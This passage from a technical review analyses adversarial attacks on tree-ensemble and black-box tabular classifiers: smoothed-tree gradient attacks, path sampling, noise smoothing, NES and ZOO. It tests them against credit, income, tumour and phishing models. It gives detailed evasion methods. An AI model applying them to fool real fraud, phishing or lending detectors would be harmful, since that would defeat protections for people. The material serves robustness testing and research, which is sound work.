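|---|---|---|---|
| STA's noise at 5% | 1,450 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Additive noise, the same for every feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive noise of 0.1 spreads | 1,500 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
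| Random start within 0.2 spreads | 3,000 | 2.4 | 0.06 |

Castiglione and colleagues reject additive noise because it ignores scale. This objection holds for the second row but not the third, where the noise is proportional to σ_j. Such noise also moves zeros and does not depend on where a scale begins. Multiplicative noise of 5%, by contrast, moves a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius by 1 degree, but the same temperature in kelvins, 293, by nearly 15. Standardising the data fixes the raw step but makes multiplicative noise worse, because an average value becomes 0 and no longer moves. The additive rows are all of little use for a one-hot column, where the sensible random move is to swap one category for another.

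Adding noise to one feature at a time suits trees, because each of their boundaries depends on a single feature. The direction to the closest adversarial example is not always perpendicular to one of these boundaries, although Castiglione and colleagues claim it is. If a tree refuses only applicants who are above 30,000 on one feature and above 40 on another, someone below both thresholds has to cross two boundaries, and the closest refused point is the corner where they meet. The noise can still reach that corner, but only through two favourable draws at different steps.

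PGD's random restarts disturb every feature at once, but only at the start of a run. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, credit the random start with helping PGD escape local optima where BIM, which always starts at x, would get stuck. Ten restarts require ten full searches, whereas noise within the search needs no extra gradients. A tester with enough time could use both. Castiglione and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

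### How much the noise helped

They compared the search with and without noise, using the version of STA that computes every path. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under attack over three folds, at the smallest tolerance, ε = 0.2.

| Model and dataset | Gradient only (%) | With noise (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, German Credit | 45.80 ± 2.87 | 44.30 ± 2.89 | 1.50 |
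| Random forest, Adult | 7.09 ± 0.15 | 7.04 ± 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Random forest, Breast Cancer | 7.62 ± 2.51 | 6.21 ± 2.39 | 1.41 |
| XGBoost, German Credit | 42.49 ± 8.35 | 36.28 ± 9.38 | 6.21 |
| XGBoost, Adult | 0.87 ± 0.31 | 0.56 ± 0.07 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost, Breast Cancer | 7.73 ± 2.18 | 7.56 ± 2.23 | 0.17 |

At ε = 0.5 and 0.8, the gains on German Credit were between 2.3 and 4.9 points, and none of the others exceeded 0.13. Those other cases had little left to gain, because the gradient alone had already brought accuracy to 0.56% or lower. The gain of 0.17 points in the last row of the table is only one tumour if the Breast Cancer data are the usual 569 cases, as seems likely from the figures.

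The largest gain, 6.21 points, is smaller than the spread across the three folds for either version of the attack. The gain could still be real, because the spread reflects differences between the three models and between their test sets, and both versions were tested on the same three. The gain within each fold would settle the question, but Castiglione and colleagues do not report it.

The evidence that noise helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. Noise helped in 15 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other three. All six comparisons at ε = 0.2 improved, which would happen by chance one time in 64. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the forests and the XGBoost models share their data. If the experimenters picked λ by its score on the test inputs, the noisy version also had an advantage from the start.

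Castiglione and colleagues call the improvement "remarkable" for two of the three datasets, but "consistent and mostly small" would be more accurate. "Remarkable" is defensible for XGBoost on German Credit, where the noise removed 15% of the remaining accuracy at ε = 0.2 and about a quarter at the larger tolerances. It is hard to justify for a second dataset.

In the paper's main results, the same attack gives 42.29% for XGBoost on German Credit at ε = 0.2, close to the 42.49% for the gradient alone and far from the 36.28% with noise. Most of the other entries are also closer to the gradient-only figures, so the comparison with rival attacks may have used little noise or none.

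The experiment did not test noise without the gradient, so some of STA's success with noise might have had nothing to do with the smoothing. Random search can do well against stepped outputs, as Square Attack did in Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing test. When they retrained the XGBoost model with examples that Square Attack had found, its robustness score against that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, so random moves evidently find real weaknesses in such models.

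### Limits measured in percentiles

Step 4 of the loop needs a range for each feature. Castiglione and colleagues set it by rank in the training data. Let F(x_j) be the share of training values at or below x_j. The feature may then move within

[ F⁻¹(F(x_j) − ε), F⁻¹(F(x_j) + ε) ].

If an applicant's income is at the 40th percentile and ε is 0.2, the search may move it anywhere between the 20th and 60th percentiles. If the 20th, 40th and 60th percentiles are 18,000, 25,000 and 33,000, the search may change an income of 25,000 to anything from 18,000 to 33,000. To compute F, the tester sorts the training values and interpolates between neighbours. When a limit falls below 0 or above 1, the natural stopping point is the smallest or largest training value.

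Each feature's range must be computed from the original x. If it were recomputed from the current point at each step, five steps of 0.2 could move a feature from the bottom of the population to the top. The printed formula has a step number on the lower limit but not on the upper one, which looks like a mistake.

Ranks handle skewed features well where the data are dense. Thresholds that separate ordinary incomes stay distinct even if a few people earn a hundred times more. In the tails, a limit on rank becomes very loose, so an applicant at the 85th percentile may move up to the highest income in the training data, however high it is.

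The tolerances are also wide in the middle of a feature's distribution. For a feature without ties, the permitted range covers on average 36% of the training values at ε = 0.2, 75% at ε = 0.5 and 96% at ε = 0.8. Every feature may use its whole range at once. At ε = 0.2, a normally distributed feature can move from the median to the 70th percentile, which is about half a standard deviation, whereas Rajhans and Khawarev stopped at 0.3. For an evenly distributed feature, a change in percentile equals the same fraction of the range, so STA's smallest tolerance is six times the one in *CaFA*.

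At ε = 0.8 the search can turn almost any applicant into almost any other, so a changed prediction may be correct because the altered applicant really is a worse risk. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed, and whom a lender would rightly refuse. Only six of the 53 studies they reviewed considered whether the true label stays the same after the change. Kireev and co-authors, one group in the review, object to requiring this, arguing that an attacker who gets what they want with a feasible record is a threat whatever its true label. That view is reasonable for fraud, but the true label matters in a test that counts wrong predictions, so STA's results at ε = 0.2 are more useful to a lender than those at 0.8.

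Ties make the percentile rule ambiguous. Suppose nine people in ten have no investment income. Their shared value of 0 occupies every rank from 0 to 0.9. If the tester assigns it the top rank, 0.9, a tolerance of 0.2 lets the feature rise from 0 to the largest value in the data. If the tester assigns it the middle rank, 0.45, the upper limit is rank 0.65, where the value is still 0, so the feature cannot rise. The same choice determines whether a one-hot column can go from 0 to 1. Castiglione and colleagues do not say how they treated ties.

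### Records that could exist

A percentile range keeps each value between the smallest and largest seen in training, but does nothing else to ensure that the record is possible. Dyrmishi and colleagues divide the missing rules into three kinds: structural constraints on a value's type and format, mutability constraints on what an attacker can change, and dependencies between features. Of the 53 studies they reviewed, 38 enforced some structural constraint, 33 protected fixed attributes, 28 respected dependencies, and only 13 did all three.

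| What the range omits | An impossible result | Repair before the test on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.40 employed, 0.35 self-employed, 0.25 retired | choose one category |
| Whole numbers | 2.4 children | round |
| Fixed attributes | a new date of birth | restore the original value |
| Linked columns | total debt unequal to the sum of its parts | recompute the total |

The first row is a particular problem for trees. A tree usually splits a one-hot column at 0.5, so the model treats this applicant as having no occupation. That alone may change the prediction, which changes back when the tester selects the largest value and restores "employed". A tester who ran the target model before this repair would have wrongly recorded a success.

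Rounded values must also stay within the permitted range. If age may rise from 40 to at most 40.8 and a split lies at 40.5, a value of 40.6 is misclassified but no permitted whole number is. It is also safer to round a copy of the point being updated than the point itself. With the step size in *CaFA*, a feature with a range of 80 years would move 0.027 years per step, so rounding the point itself to the nearest year after each step would cancel every move.

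*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) checked which attacks altered attributes that should stay fixed. Three never did, but only because they could not change one-hot columns at all. STA's noise cannot change these columns either, so an unchanged "marital status" in its output does not necessarily mean that the search is constrained to keep such attributes fixed.

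Ben-Tov and colleagues' method for choosing categories would suit STA. It adds up the gradient of each one-hot column over the whole search and selects the category with the largest total. Because it only compares gradients with one another, it can still identify the most harmful category from a slope of 10⁻⁶, which is far too small to push a column from 0 to 0.5. They tested it on neural networks, but the search would work the same way with gradients from a smoothed surrogate and a final check on the trees.

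Counting impossible records as successful attacks can change a test's conclusion. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions from four features, two of them categorical. HopSkipJump changed the model's prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 connections, but it used values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues converted its results into valid records, the figure fell to 42.9%. Weighting the unconverted results by their distance from the original records reduced the 81.8% to an effective 0.12%.

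Valid attacks can still be strong. In the same test, an attack called A2PM, which moves numbers within observed intervals and swaps only valid combinations of categories, changed 89.2% of predictions. It took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. A2PM applies the rules throughout its search, whereas the converted version of HopSkipJump applies them only at the end, which can undo a success already found. On Silva and colleagues' scale from 0 to 100, the model's worst-case robustness was 73 under the unconstrained attacks, after the discount for distance, and 13 under the valid ones. *TabularBench* (2024) similarly reports that, for neural networks with standard training, robustness to unconstrained attacks had no relation to robustness to valid ones.

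Linked columns are the hardest to handle, because someone has to know the links. In a bank's marketing data, for example, a customer with no previous contacts must have "unknown" as the outcome of the previous campaign. Ben-Tov and colleagues extract such links automatically from the training data, then use a constraint solver to change as few features as possible to make the record comply. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) adopts their method, on the grounds that clipping is enough for images but not for tables with mixed columns.

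The extracted rules are imperfect. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose 5,000 of them for the bank data. About 12% of genuine test records broke at least one of these rules, and a quarter of the deliberately corrupted records broke none. Limiting violations before repair helps. On a phishing dataset, with an older type of extracted rule, only 3.3% of the examples from ordinary PGD complied before repair, compared with 77.7% of those from *CaFA*. After repair, 67.1% of the PGD examples and 87.6% of the *CaFA* examples both complied and fooled the model.

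Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to build the altered web pages by hand, starting from 11 real phishing sites, and succeeded for up to about 55% of them. Using the extracted rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link on a page.

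## Sampling one path per tree instead of computing them all

Each step of the search needs the surrogate's gradient, and computing it exactly means including every split of every tree, even those the original tree would never reach from this input. A second version of STA, which Castiglione and colleagues call STA-Sampling, estimates the gradient by following one random path down each tree. This takes less computation, but the estimate is noisy.

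### Counting the splits

A full tree of depth d has 2ᵈ − 1 splits, and a path from the root to a leaf passes d of them. For 100 full trees, the numbers of splits are:

| Depth | Exact gradient | One path per tree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500 | 400 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 6,300 | 600 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 102,300 | 1,000 | 102.3 |

The exact counts apply when the program computes each split once and reuses the result for every path through it. If the program instead evaluates the formula separately for each path, it handles 64 factors instead of 15 in a tree of depth 4, and 10,240 instead of 1,023 at depth 10.

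Suppose a tester attacks a million inputs with 100 steps each, on a machine that evaluates a billion sigmoids per second. At depth 4, the exact gradients take 150 seconds and the sampled ones take 40, a saving that hardly justifies any loss of accuracy. At depth 10, the exact gradients take nearly three hours, while the sampled ones take 100 seconds.

Running time depends on more than these counts. *A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving* (2020) describes a system that can evaluate every split of an ordinary hard tree by matrix multiplication, although a prediction needs only one path. This is often faster despite the extra arithmetic, because software built for neural networks runs a few large operations faster than many small ones. But in the worst case the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of nodes, so the method suits shallow trees better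 than deep ones. *Flexible Modeling and Multitask Learning using Differentiable Tree Ensembles* (2022) similarly computes the soft splits of all trees in parallel. *Fast Inference of Tree Ensembles on ARM Devices* (2023) notes that these methods are unsuitable for small devices without hardware for such parallel computation. Even on graphics processors, Castiglione and colleagues found sampling two to eight times faster than computing the exact gradient.

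### The log-derivative identity

The share of the input that reaches the end of path p, πₚ(x), is the product of the shares Qₗ(x) at the splits along that path. The output of one smoothed tree is Σₚ aₚπₚ(x). The leaf values aₚ do not depend on x, so the gradient is Σₚ aₚ∇πₚ(x).

This sum still runs over every path. To estimate it from a random path, we need to rewrite it as an average weighted by the probabilities πₚ. The chain rule gives ∇log πₚ = ∇πₚ / πₚ, and therefore ∇πₚ = πₚ∇log πₚ. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

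∇D̃(x) = Σₚ πₚ(x) · aₚ · Σₗ ∇log Qₗ(x).

The right-hand side is the expected value of aₚ Σₗ ∇log Qₗ(x) when path p is drawn with probability πₚ(x). The ensemble's gradient is the sum of these expectations over the trees, each weighted by wₜ.

The middle expression in Castiglione and colleagues' derivation puts ∇log Qₗ inside the product over splits, but it should be in a separate sum. With several features, this would multiply gradient vectors together, which has no clear meaning. Their final formula, for a single sampled path, is correct.

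For a sigmoid split on feature j, the derivative of the log share is (1 − q)/(τσ_j) on the "greater than" branch and −q/(τσ_j) on the other. The procedure for one tree is:

1. Start at the root, with a total of zero for every feature.
2. At each split, compute q and draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below q, take the "greater than" branch and add (1 − q)/(τσ_j) to the total for feature j. Otherwise take the other branch and subtract q/(τσ_j).
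3. At the leaf, multiply all the totals by the leaf value and the tree's weight.

The tester samples one path through each tree, using new random numbers for each, and adds up the results. Each path is one the original tree might take if the tester added fresh logistic noise to the input at every split, as in the equivalence described earlier.

This kind of estimate is called the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, a survey by Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), traces it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing nuclear reactors. The estimator requires the derivative of the path probabilities but not of the leaf value, so it works even though leaf values jump from one leaf to the next. It also relies on swapping the derivative and the average, which is valid only under some conditions.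 A tree always meets them because it has finitely many paths and their probabilities are smooth.

### The noise in one path

Take the earlier tree with splits at 3 and 5, again with x = 4 and τσ_j = 1. Let the leaf above 5 have value 1, a vote for the wrong class, and let the other two leaves have value 0.

| Leaf | Probability | Leaf value | Sum of log derivatives | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
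| x ≤ 3 | 0.269 | 0 | −0.731 | 0 |
| 3 < x ≤ 5 | 0.534 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x > 5 | 0.197 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact gradient is 0.197. (The misprinted expression would give 0.039.) One sampled path returns 1 with probability 0.197 and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is √(0.197 × 0.803), or about 0.40, which is about twice the gradient.

A forest averages its trees. If 100 trees resemble this one and each has its own random numbers, the standard deviation of the average is 0.40/√100, or about 0.04. That is about 20% of the gradient, 0.197, so the estimate is accurate enough to guide a search. This works even if the trees are identical, as long as the random numbers are independent. If all 100 trees shared the same draws, the standard deviation would stay at 0.40.

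Castiglione and colleagues conjecture that one sample per tree is enough because the ensemble smooths out the noise. The arithmetic supports this when many trees push a feature in the same direction. If only ten of the 100 trees split on the feature, however, the error rises to 64% of the gradient. If 55 trees push it up and 45 push it down, the net gradient falls to about 0.02 while the noise stays at 0.04, and the estimate has the wrong sign about three times in ten.

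The search also averages over its steps. While the point moves little, 25 steps draw 2,500 paths, which reduces the error in the total movement by another factor of five. The error falls by the full factor only if the update adds the gradient itself. An attack that takes the sign at each step turns every small error of direction into a full step the wrong way. With 55 trees against 45, it would advance at about 38% of its normal speed.

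The experimental results match the favourable case. The table shows accuracy under attack at ε = 0.2 for random forests on three datasets and XGBoost on two.

| Model and dataset | Every path (%) | One path per tree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, German Credit | 44.80 | 45.60 |
| Random forest, Adult | 7.07 | 7.11 |
| Random forest, Breast Cancer | 7.38 | 8.97 |
| XGBoost, German Credit | 42.29 | 42.29 |
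| XGBoost, Adult | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The largest difference, 1.59 points, amounts to about nine tumours. At the two larger tolerances, no difference exceeds 0.6 points. Across the 15 comparisons, sampling was weaker in eight, stronger in three and tied in four. Castiglione and colleagues call the loss slight and not statistically significant because the error ranges overlap. As in the earlier noise experiment, overlapping ranges prove little, but the loss is clearly small. The forests were shallow, though, so these results are weak evidence about deep trees, where sampling saves the most computation.

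Sampling is somewhat noisier in deeper trees. Each term in the sum of log derivatives averages zero given the splits above it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the splits are similarly soft, going from depth 4 to depth 10 multiplies the variance of the sum by 2.5. The compute ratio in the table rises by a factor of 27 over the same range, so a tester with deep trees can draw many more samples per tree and still save time.

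### Low temperatures make it worse

In the running example, with one split at 5, a feature spread of 2 and x = 4, a sampled path contributes to the gradient only if it reaches the leaf with value 1. Such paths become rare as the temperature falls.

| Temperature τ | Exact slope | Share of draws that are not zero | Standard deviation of one draw | Similar trees needed for an error of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
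| 1 | 0.118 | 38% | 0.15 | 41 |
| 0.32 | 0.224 | 17% | 0.49 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.7% | 0.40 | 3,700 |

At τ = 0.1, about 149 draws in 150 return a slope of zero, and the other returns 150 times the true slope. The exact gradient is small but usable at this temperature, whereas an estimate from 100 sampled trees is zero about half the time. A temperature that suits the exact search may therefore be too low for the sampled one, so a tester who switches between them should retune it.

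With two classes, a tester can avoid much of this noise by counting votes for the true class instead of the wrong one. The vote shares add up to 1, so the two gradients differ only in sign, but their sampled estimates have very different errors. In the running example, the nearby leaf has the value 1 for the true class, so nearly every draw returns almost the right slope. At τ = 0.1, the standard deviation falls from 12 times the slope to 8% of it. This works well as long as the nearby leaf votes for the true class, as most do when the model is confidently right.

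### Baselines

Switching classes is a special case of a general method. The log derivatives average zero over all paths, so subtracting any constant c from the leaf values leaves the average estimate unchanged:

∇D̃(x) = E[ (aₚ − c) · Σₗ ∇log Qₗ(x) ].

The constant c is called a baseline. Counting true-class votes is equivalent to setting c = 1 and reversing the sign. *Collective is different* (2025) gives c* = E[aS²]/E[S²] as the constant that minimises the variance, where S is the sum of log derivatives. For the two-split tree, c* is 0.197/0.340, or 0.578, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.397 to 0.211. Achieving the same reduction by sampling more would take about 3.6 times as many samples.

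The tree's average output, the more obvious baseline, can increase the variance, and Mohamed and colleagues warn that a running average does not guarantee a reduction. Suppose a tree has one split, with τσ_j = 1, q = 0.9, and a value of 1 on the "greater than" side and 0 on the other. The slope is 0.09. The standard deviation of a one-draw estimate is 0.03 without a baseline and 0.24 with the average output of 0.9 as the baseline. The best constant baseline is 0.1, which makes every draw return exactly 0.09.

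In practice the tester has to estimate the baseline. A popular method is to draw several paths and set each path's baseline to the average leaf value of the others. This leave-one-out estimate stays unbiased because, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, the other draws are independent of the one they correct. *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators* (2022) notes that the method works well for training models with discrete hidden variables, and that more elaborate corrections don't help much unless they track the function closely.

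Drawing N samples divides the variance by N but also multiplies the computation by N. Mohamed and colleagues recommend judging any cleverer method against simply drawing more samples. The table gives this comparison for the two-split tree.

| Method | Paths per tree | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the wrong class | 1 | 0.397 |
| Votes for the true class | 1 | 0.324 |
| Half the difference between the two votes | 1 | 0.215 |
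| Best constant baseline, if known | 1 | 0.211 |
| Plain average | 2 | 0.281 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 2 | 0.305 |
| Likeliest path computed, one other sampled | 2 | 0.230 |
| Plain average | 4 | 0.199 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 4 | 0.176 |

With two paths, the leave-one-out baseline is so noisy that it does worse than plain averaging. With four it does better, but four paths through a tree of depth 4 pass through 16 splits, and the exact gradient needs only 15. For trees this shallow, computing every path is therefore better than sampling more than three. A baseline of half the difference between the votes takes no extra computation and comes close to the best baseline in this example.

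### Summing the likeliest paths

*Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions* (Liu, Regier and colleagues, 2018) computes the contributions of the k most probable outcomes exactly and samples only from the rest. Multiplying the sampled part by the total probability of the remaining outcomes keeps the estimate unbiased, and the paper proves that the estimate's variance is at most that probability times the original variance.

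In the two-split tree, the likeliest path ends in the middle leaf and contributes 0 to the estimate. The tester draws from the other two leaves, which together have probability 0.466, and records 0.466 if the draw lands above 5 and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.230, compared with 0.281 for two ordinary draws. Liu and colleagues prove that, for the same number of evaluations, some computable choice of k is always at least as good as plain averaging.

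The gain depends on how concentrated the probabilities are. In one of their experiments, with eight outcomes, computing one outcome exactly removed nearly all the variance when that outcome had most of the probability, but little when all eight were equally likely. The method therefore suits low temperatures, where almost the whole input follows the original tree's path and ordinary sampling performs worst.

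Liu and colleagues assume that finding the most likely outcomes takes little computation. In a tree, the tester can search from the root, always extending the partial path with the largest share of the probability so far. A path's share never grows as the path gets longer, so the first complete path the search selects is the most likely one. At a high temperature, the search may explore much of the tree, which cancels the saving in computation.

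Another approach removes the sampling altogether. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so every leaf keeps some share. Hazimeh, Ponomareva and colleagues (2020), in *The Tree Ensemble Layer*, replace it with a cubic curve that reaches both values exactly:

S(t) = −2t³/γ³ + 3t/(2γ) + ½ for t between −γ/2 and γ/2, with 0 below that range and 1 above.

A program can skip every branch whose share is zero and still compute an exact gradient. In an experiment with ensembles of ten trees, training time with sigmoids rose steeply beyond depth 6, and at depth 10 training with the cubic curve was more than ten times faster. The two had about the same predictive accuracy.

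The slope is exactly zero outside the range, so an attack faces the plateau again. In the running example, with t measured in feature spreads, the input is half a spread from the split, so γ must exceed 1 to give any gradient. Hazimeh and colleagues also saved computation because training reduced the number of leaves each input reached. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, the average soon fell to about one. A surrogate's thresholds are fixed, so its saving depends on how many of them lie near the input.

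### Bias from a nonlinear loss

Castiglione and colleagues call their sampled gradient unbiased. This is correct for the gradient of the surrogate's output, but the search climbs the loss J. By the chain rule,

∇J = J′(M̃) · ∇M̃,

so a program that samples paths may have to estimate both factors. If it takes both from the same paths, their errors are correlated and the product is wrong on average.

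If the loss is the square of the wrong-class vote share, the exact gradient for the two-split tree is 2 × 0.197 × 0.197, or 0.077. A single sampled path that ends above 5 gives an output of 1 and a gradient of 1, so the estimated loss gradient is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. Such a path is sampled with probability 0.197 and all others contribute 0, so the estimate averages 0.393, about five times the exact value. With 100 similar trees, the average is 0.080, which is 4% too large.

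Taking more steps or restarting the search reduces the noise but not this bias, which falls only if each step uses a better estimate. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that, for any inexact inner estimate, the average of some nonlinear functions stays wrong however many times the outer calculation is repeated.

Separate samples are one remedy. The tester draws one set of paths for the output and another for its gradient, which doubles the cost of sampling. For the squared loss this removes the bias completely, because J′ is proportional to the output. For the common logarithmic loss it removes only part. *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (2025) approximates this kind of error with a Taylor expansion: the average of g(m̂), for a noisy estimate m̂, is off by about half of g″ times the variance of m̂. With 100 copies of the two-split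 tree, that makes the gradient of −log(1 − M̃) about 1.2% too large with shared samples and 0.25% too large with separate ones. (The calculation ignores the remote chance that all 100 sampled paths vote for the wrong class, which would make the loss infinite.)

The remaining error matters even less with two classes, because J′ is then a single number that multiplies the whole gradient. An independent error in J′ changes the length of a step but not the average direction. With more classes, each class has its own factor, and errors in these factors can change the direction.

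Drawing N paths per tree divides the bias by N and the noise by √N, but takes N times the computation. A good baseline also reduces both. With c = 0.578, the 4% error for the squared loss falls to about 1%. *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo* (2019) describes a way to remove the bias entirely. The method draws a random sample size, measures how much the nonlinear function changes when two half-samples are pooled, and divides that change by the probability of drawing that size. It then adds the function's value at a single draw. Under suitable conditions on the function, the variance and expected computation are finite. The method is too complicated to be worth using for a 1% error in a gradient that already has 20% noise.

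The simplest remedy is a linear loss, such as the vote share of a rival class minus that of the true class. J′ is then constant, so the tester doesn't need to estimate the output, and sampling the gradient introduces no bias. With two classes, this loss also has the lower noise that comes from using the difference between votes. For XGBoost, the tester can use the raw sum of leaf values before the model converts it into a probability.

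With more than two classes, the tester has to pick the rival class before drawing the paths, because picking whichever class leads in the sampled votes would make the loss nonlinear again. One pass through the original trees is enough to choose the rival, and it takes 400 comparisons for the 100 trees of depth 4.

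## Smoothing a black-box model by averaging noisy queries

A tester with only black-box access, who cannot soften a tree's splits, can still smooth the model by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of an input. The average varies gradually with the input, even when each output is only 0 or 1. The method works on any model, but each noisy copy requires a query, and the number of queries needed grows with the number of features.

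### The gradient of an average

Let f be the target model's output, for example its score for the wrong class. The smoothed function is

F(x) = E[ f(x + su) ],

where u holds one independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each feature, E is the average over those draws, and s is the smoothing radius. Yu (2020), in *Randomized smoothing*, a set of lecture notes, gives its gradient as

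∇F(x) = E[ u · f(x + su) ] / s.

The right side contains no derivative of f. If z is a noisy copy of x and p is the normal density with standard deviation s, then F(x) = ∫ f(z) p(z − x) dz. Moving x shifts the density that weights the model's answers but leaves f(z) unchanged at every z, so only p, which is smooth, has to be differentiated. The derivative of p(z − x) with respect to x is p(z − x) times (z − x)/s², and (z − x)/s² equals u/s. This is the log-derivative identity from the last section, with the noise at the model's input instead of at its splits.

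In the running example, the tree has one split at 5, and x = 4. With s = 1, a noisy copy lands above the split if u exceeds 1, so F(4) is 0.159. At x = 4.1, u only has to exceed 0.9, and F rises to 0.184. The tree outputs 0 at both points, but more of the noisy copies around 4.1 cross the split. The formula shows that F is increasing without moving x, because the copies that return 1 all have a positive u.

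The identity holds for any bounded f, even one with jumps, but the usual guarantees on the approximation gap are less general. Yu bounds the gap by sL√d for d features if f is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. No L satisfies this for a tree, because its output jumps over an arbitrarily short distance. If the tree's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the gap is still at most the probability that the noise changes the output. Near a threshold that probability can approach one half, so the tester has to query the tree once more for each candidate, without noise.

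### Choosing the radius

The table gives the slope of F at x = 4 in the running example and the standard error of an estimate from 100 queries. The variance of a single query's estimate is E[u²f²]/s² minus the squared slope. At s = 1 the variance is 0.401 − 0.059 = 0.342, so the standard deviation is 0.585. The standard error for 100 queries is a tenth of that.

| Radius s | Share of copies above 5 | True slope | Error with 100 queries | Error relative to slope |
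|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.176 | 0.030 | 17% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.242 | 0.058 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.108 | 0.072 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 1,800% |

At s = 0.25, the split is four standard deviations away, and about one query in 32,000 crosses it. A batch of 100 queries therefore gives an estimated slope of exactly zero 99.7% of the time. When one query does cross, the estimate is about 300 times too large.

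The slope is steepest when s equals the distance to the split, which is 1 here. A larger radius reduces the relative error further, but only because this tree has no other split to blur. In an ensemble, a large radius mixes in thresholds that are irrelevant to the nearest adversarial example, much as a high temperature does in STA. A black-box tester does not know the distances to the thresholds, so must choose the radius by testing candidates on the target model. If nearly every noisy copy gets the same answer as x, the radius is too small, and the tester can see this without extra queries.

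With several features, the tester should scale the noise by each feature's spread, as STA does with its splits. The tester then adds sσ_j·u_j to feature j and divides by sσ_j instead of s. (The running example has a spread of 2, so its s = 1 is half a spread.) Estimating the spreads requires some data, so a tester with only query access may have to guess them.

Normal noise also requires f to be defined everywhere, as Yu points out, and a live system may reject a record with fractional categories. Whole-number fields such as age cause no problem, because rounding the noisy value before sending it produces another step function. For a category, the tester can assign each valid value a probability, draw values at random with those probabilities, and apply the log-derivative identity to them.

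### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) are optimisation methods that search with a cloud of random samples instead of a gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, turned one variant into an attack on image classifiers. They wanted a particular wrong label, so f was the model's probability for that label. One attack runs as follows:

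1. Draw 25 random vectors u.
2. For each u, query the model at x + su and at x − su.
3. Multiply u by the first answer minus the second, average over the 25 pairs, and divide by 2s.
4. Move every feature by a fixed step in the direction of the estimate's sign, and pull it back into the permitted box if it has left.
5. Repeat from step 1, with the new point as x, until the model returns the chosen label or the queries run out.

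Pairing the samples leaves the average estimate unchanged, because u and −u are equally likely. In the running example, arranging 100 queries in 50 pairs reduces the error only from 0.058 to 0.053. The gain is much larger when f contains a big constant. Suppose a forest of 100 trees gives the wrong class a score of 0.40, and crossing the split at 5 raises it to 0.41. The true slope is then 0.0024. The error from 100 unpaired queries is about 0.040, or 17 times the slope, because each draw multiplies the 0.40 by a random u. Subtracting the two outputs in a pair removes the 0.40 and cuts the error to 0.0005. Subtracting f(x) from every output, as a baseline like those for sampled paths, does almost as well and takes one extra query per batch.

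Ilyas and colleagues set s to 0.001 for pixel values. That suits a neural network, whose output changes slightly whenever the input does. It would fail on a tree. In the running example, a radius of 0.001 feature spreads puts the split 500 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of queries would ever cross it. Anyone who runs NES on a tree ensemble with default settings from the image literature may therefore get results that reflect the choice of radius rather than the model's behavior.

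### One feature at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, took a more direct route. They change one feature by a small amount h in each direction and compute

[ f(x + h·e_j) − f(x − h·e_j) ] / 2h,

where e_j is 1 for feature j and 0 for all others. They set h to 0.0001 throughout. In the running example this compares f(4.0001) with f(3.9999) and returns zero. If the split happened to lie within 0.0001 of the input, the same formula would return 5,000. This is how ZOO came to report a fragile phishing detector as robust in the test by Rajhans and Khawarev.

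A larger h fixes much of the problem. With h = 1.5, the formula gives (1 − 0)/3, or 0.333, which is the exact slope of a smoothed function, the average of f over uniform noise between −h and h in that one feature. So ZOO with a wide step also smooths the model using only queries, and for a single feature it needs two queries and has no sampling error.

Coordinate differences change one feature at a time and hold the others fixed. If an adversarial example requires two features to cross their thresholds together, every coordinate difference is zero, whatever the value of h. NES moves all the features at once. If both splits are one radius away, one query in 40 crosses them both. With ten such splits, one query in 100 million crosses them all, and doubling the radius raises this only to about one in 130,000. STA can handle the same ten splits at a temperature of 1, because it multiplies ten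 known shares to get a slope of 2 × 10⁻⁵. It has access to the model's internals and can calculate small probabilities exactly, whereas NES has to keep querying until a sample crosses all ten splits.

### More features, more queries

Suppose we add features that the one-split tree never uses. Their true slopes are zero, but the estimate gives them nonzero slopes because the result of each noisy query multiplies every entry of u. With 50 pairs at s = 1, each unused feature adds an error of about 0.040. These errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so with enough unused features their total exceeds the used feature's slope of 0.242. The table shows the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 when the estimated direction is perfect and 0 when it is useless.

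| Features | Cosine with 100 queries | Queries for a cosine of 0.9 | Queries for all coordinate differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 120 | 20 |
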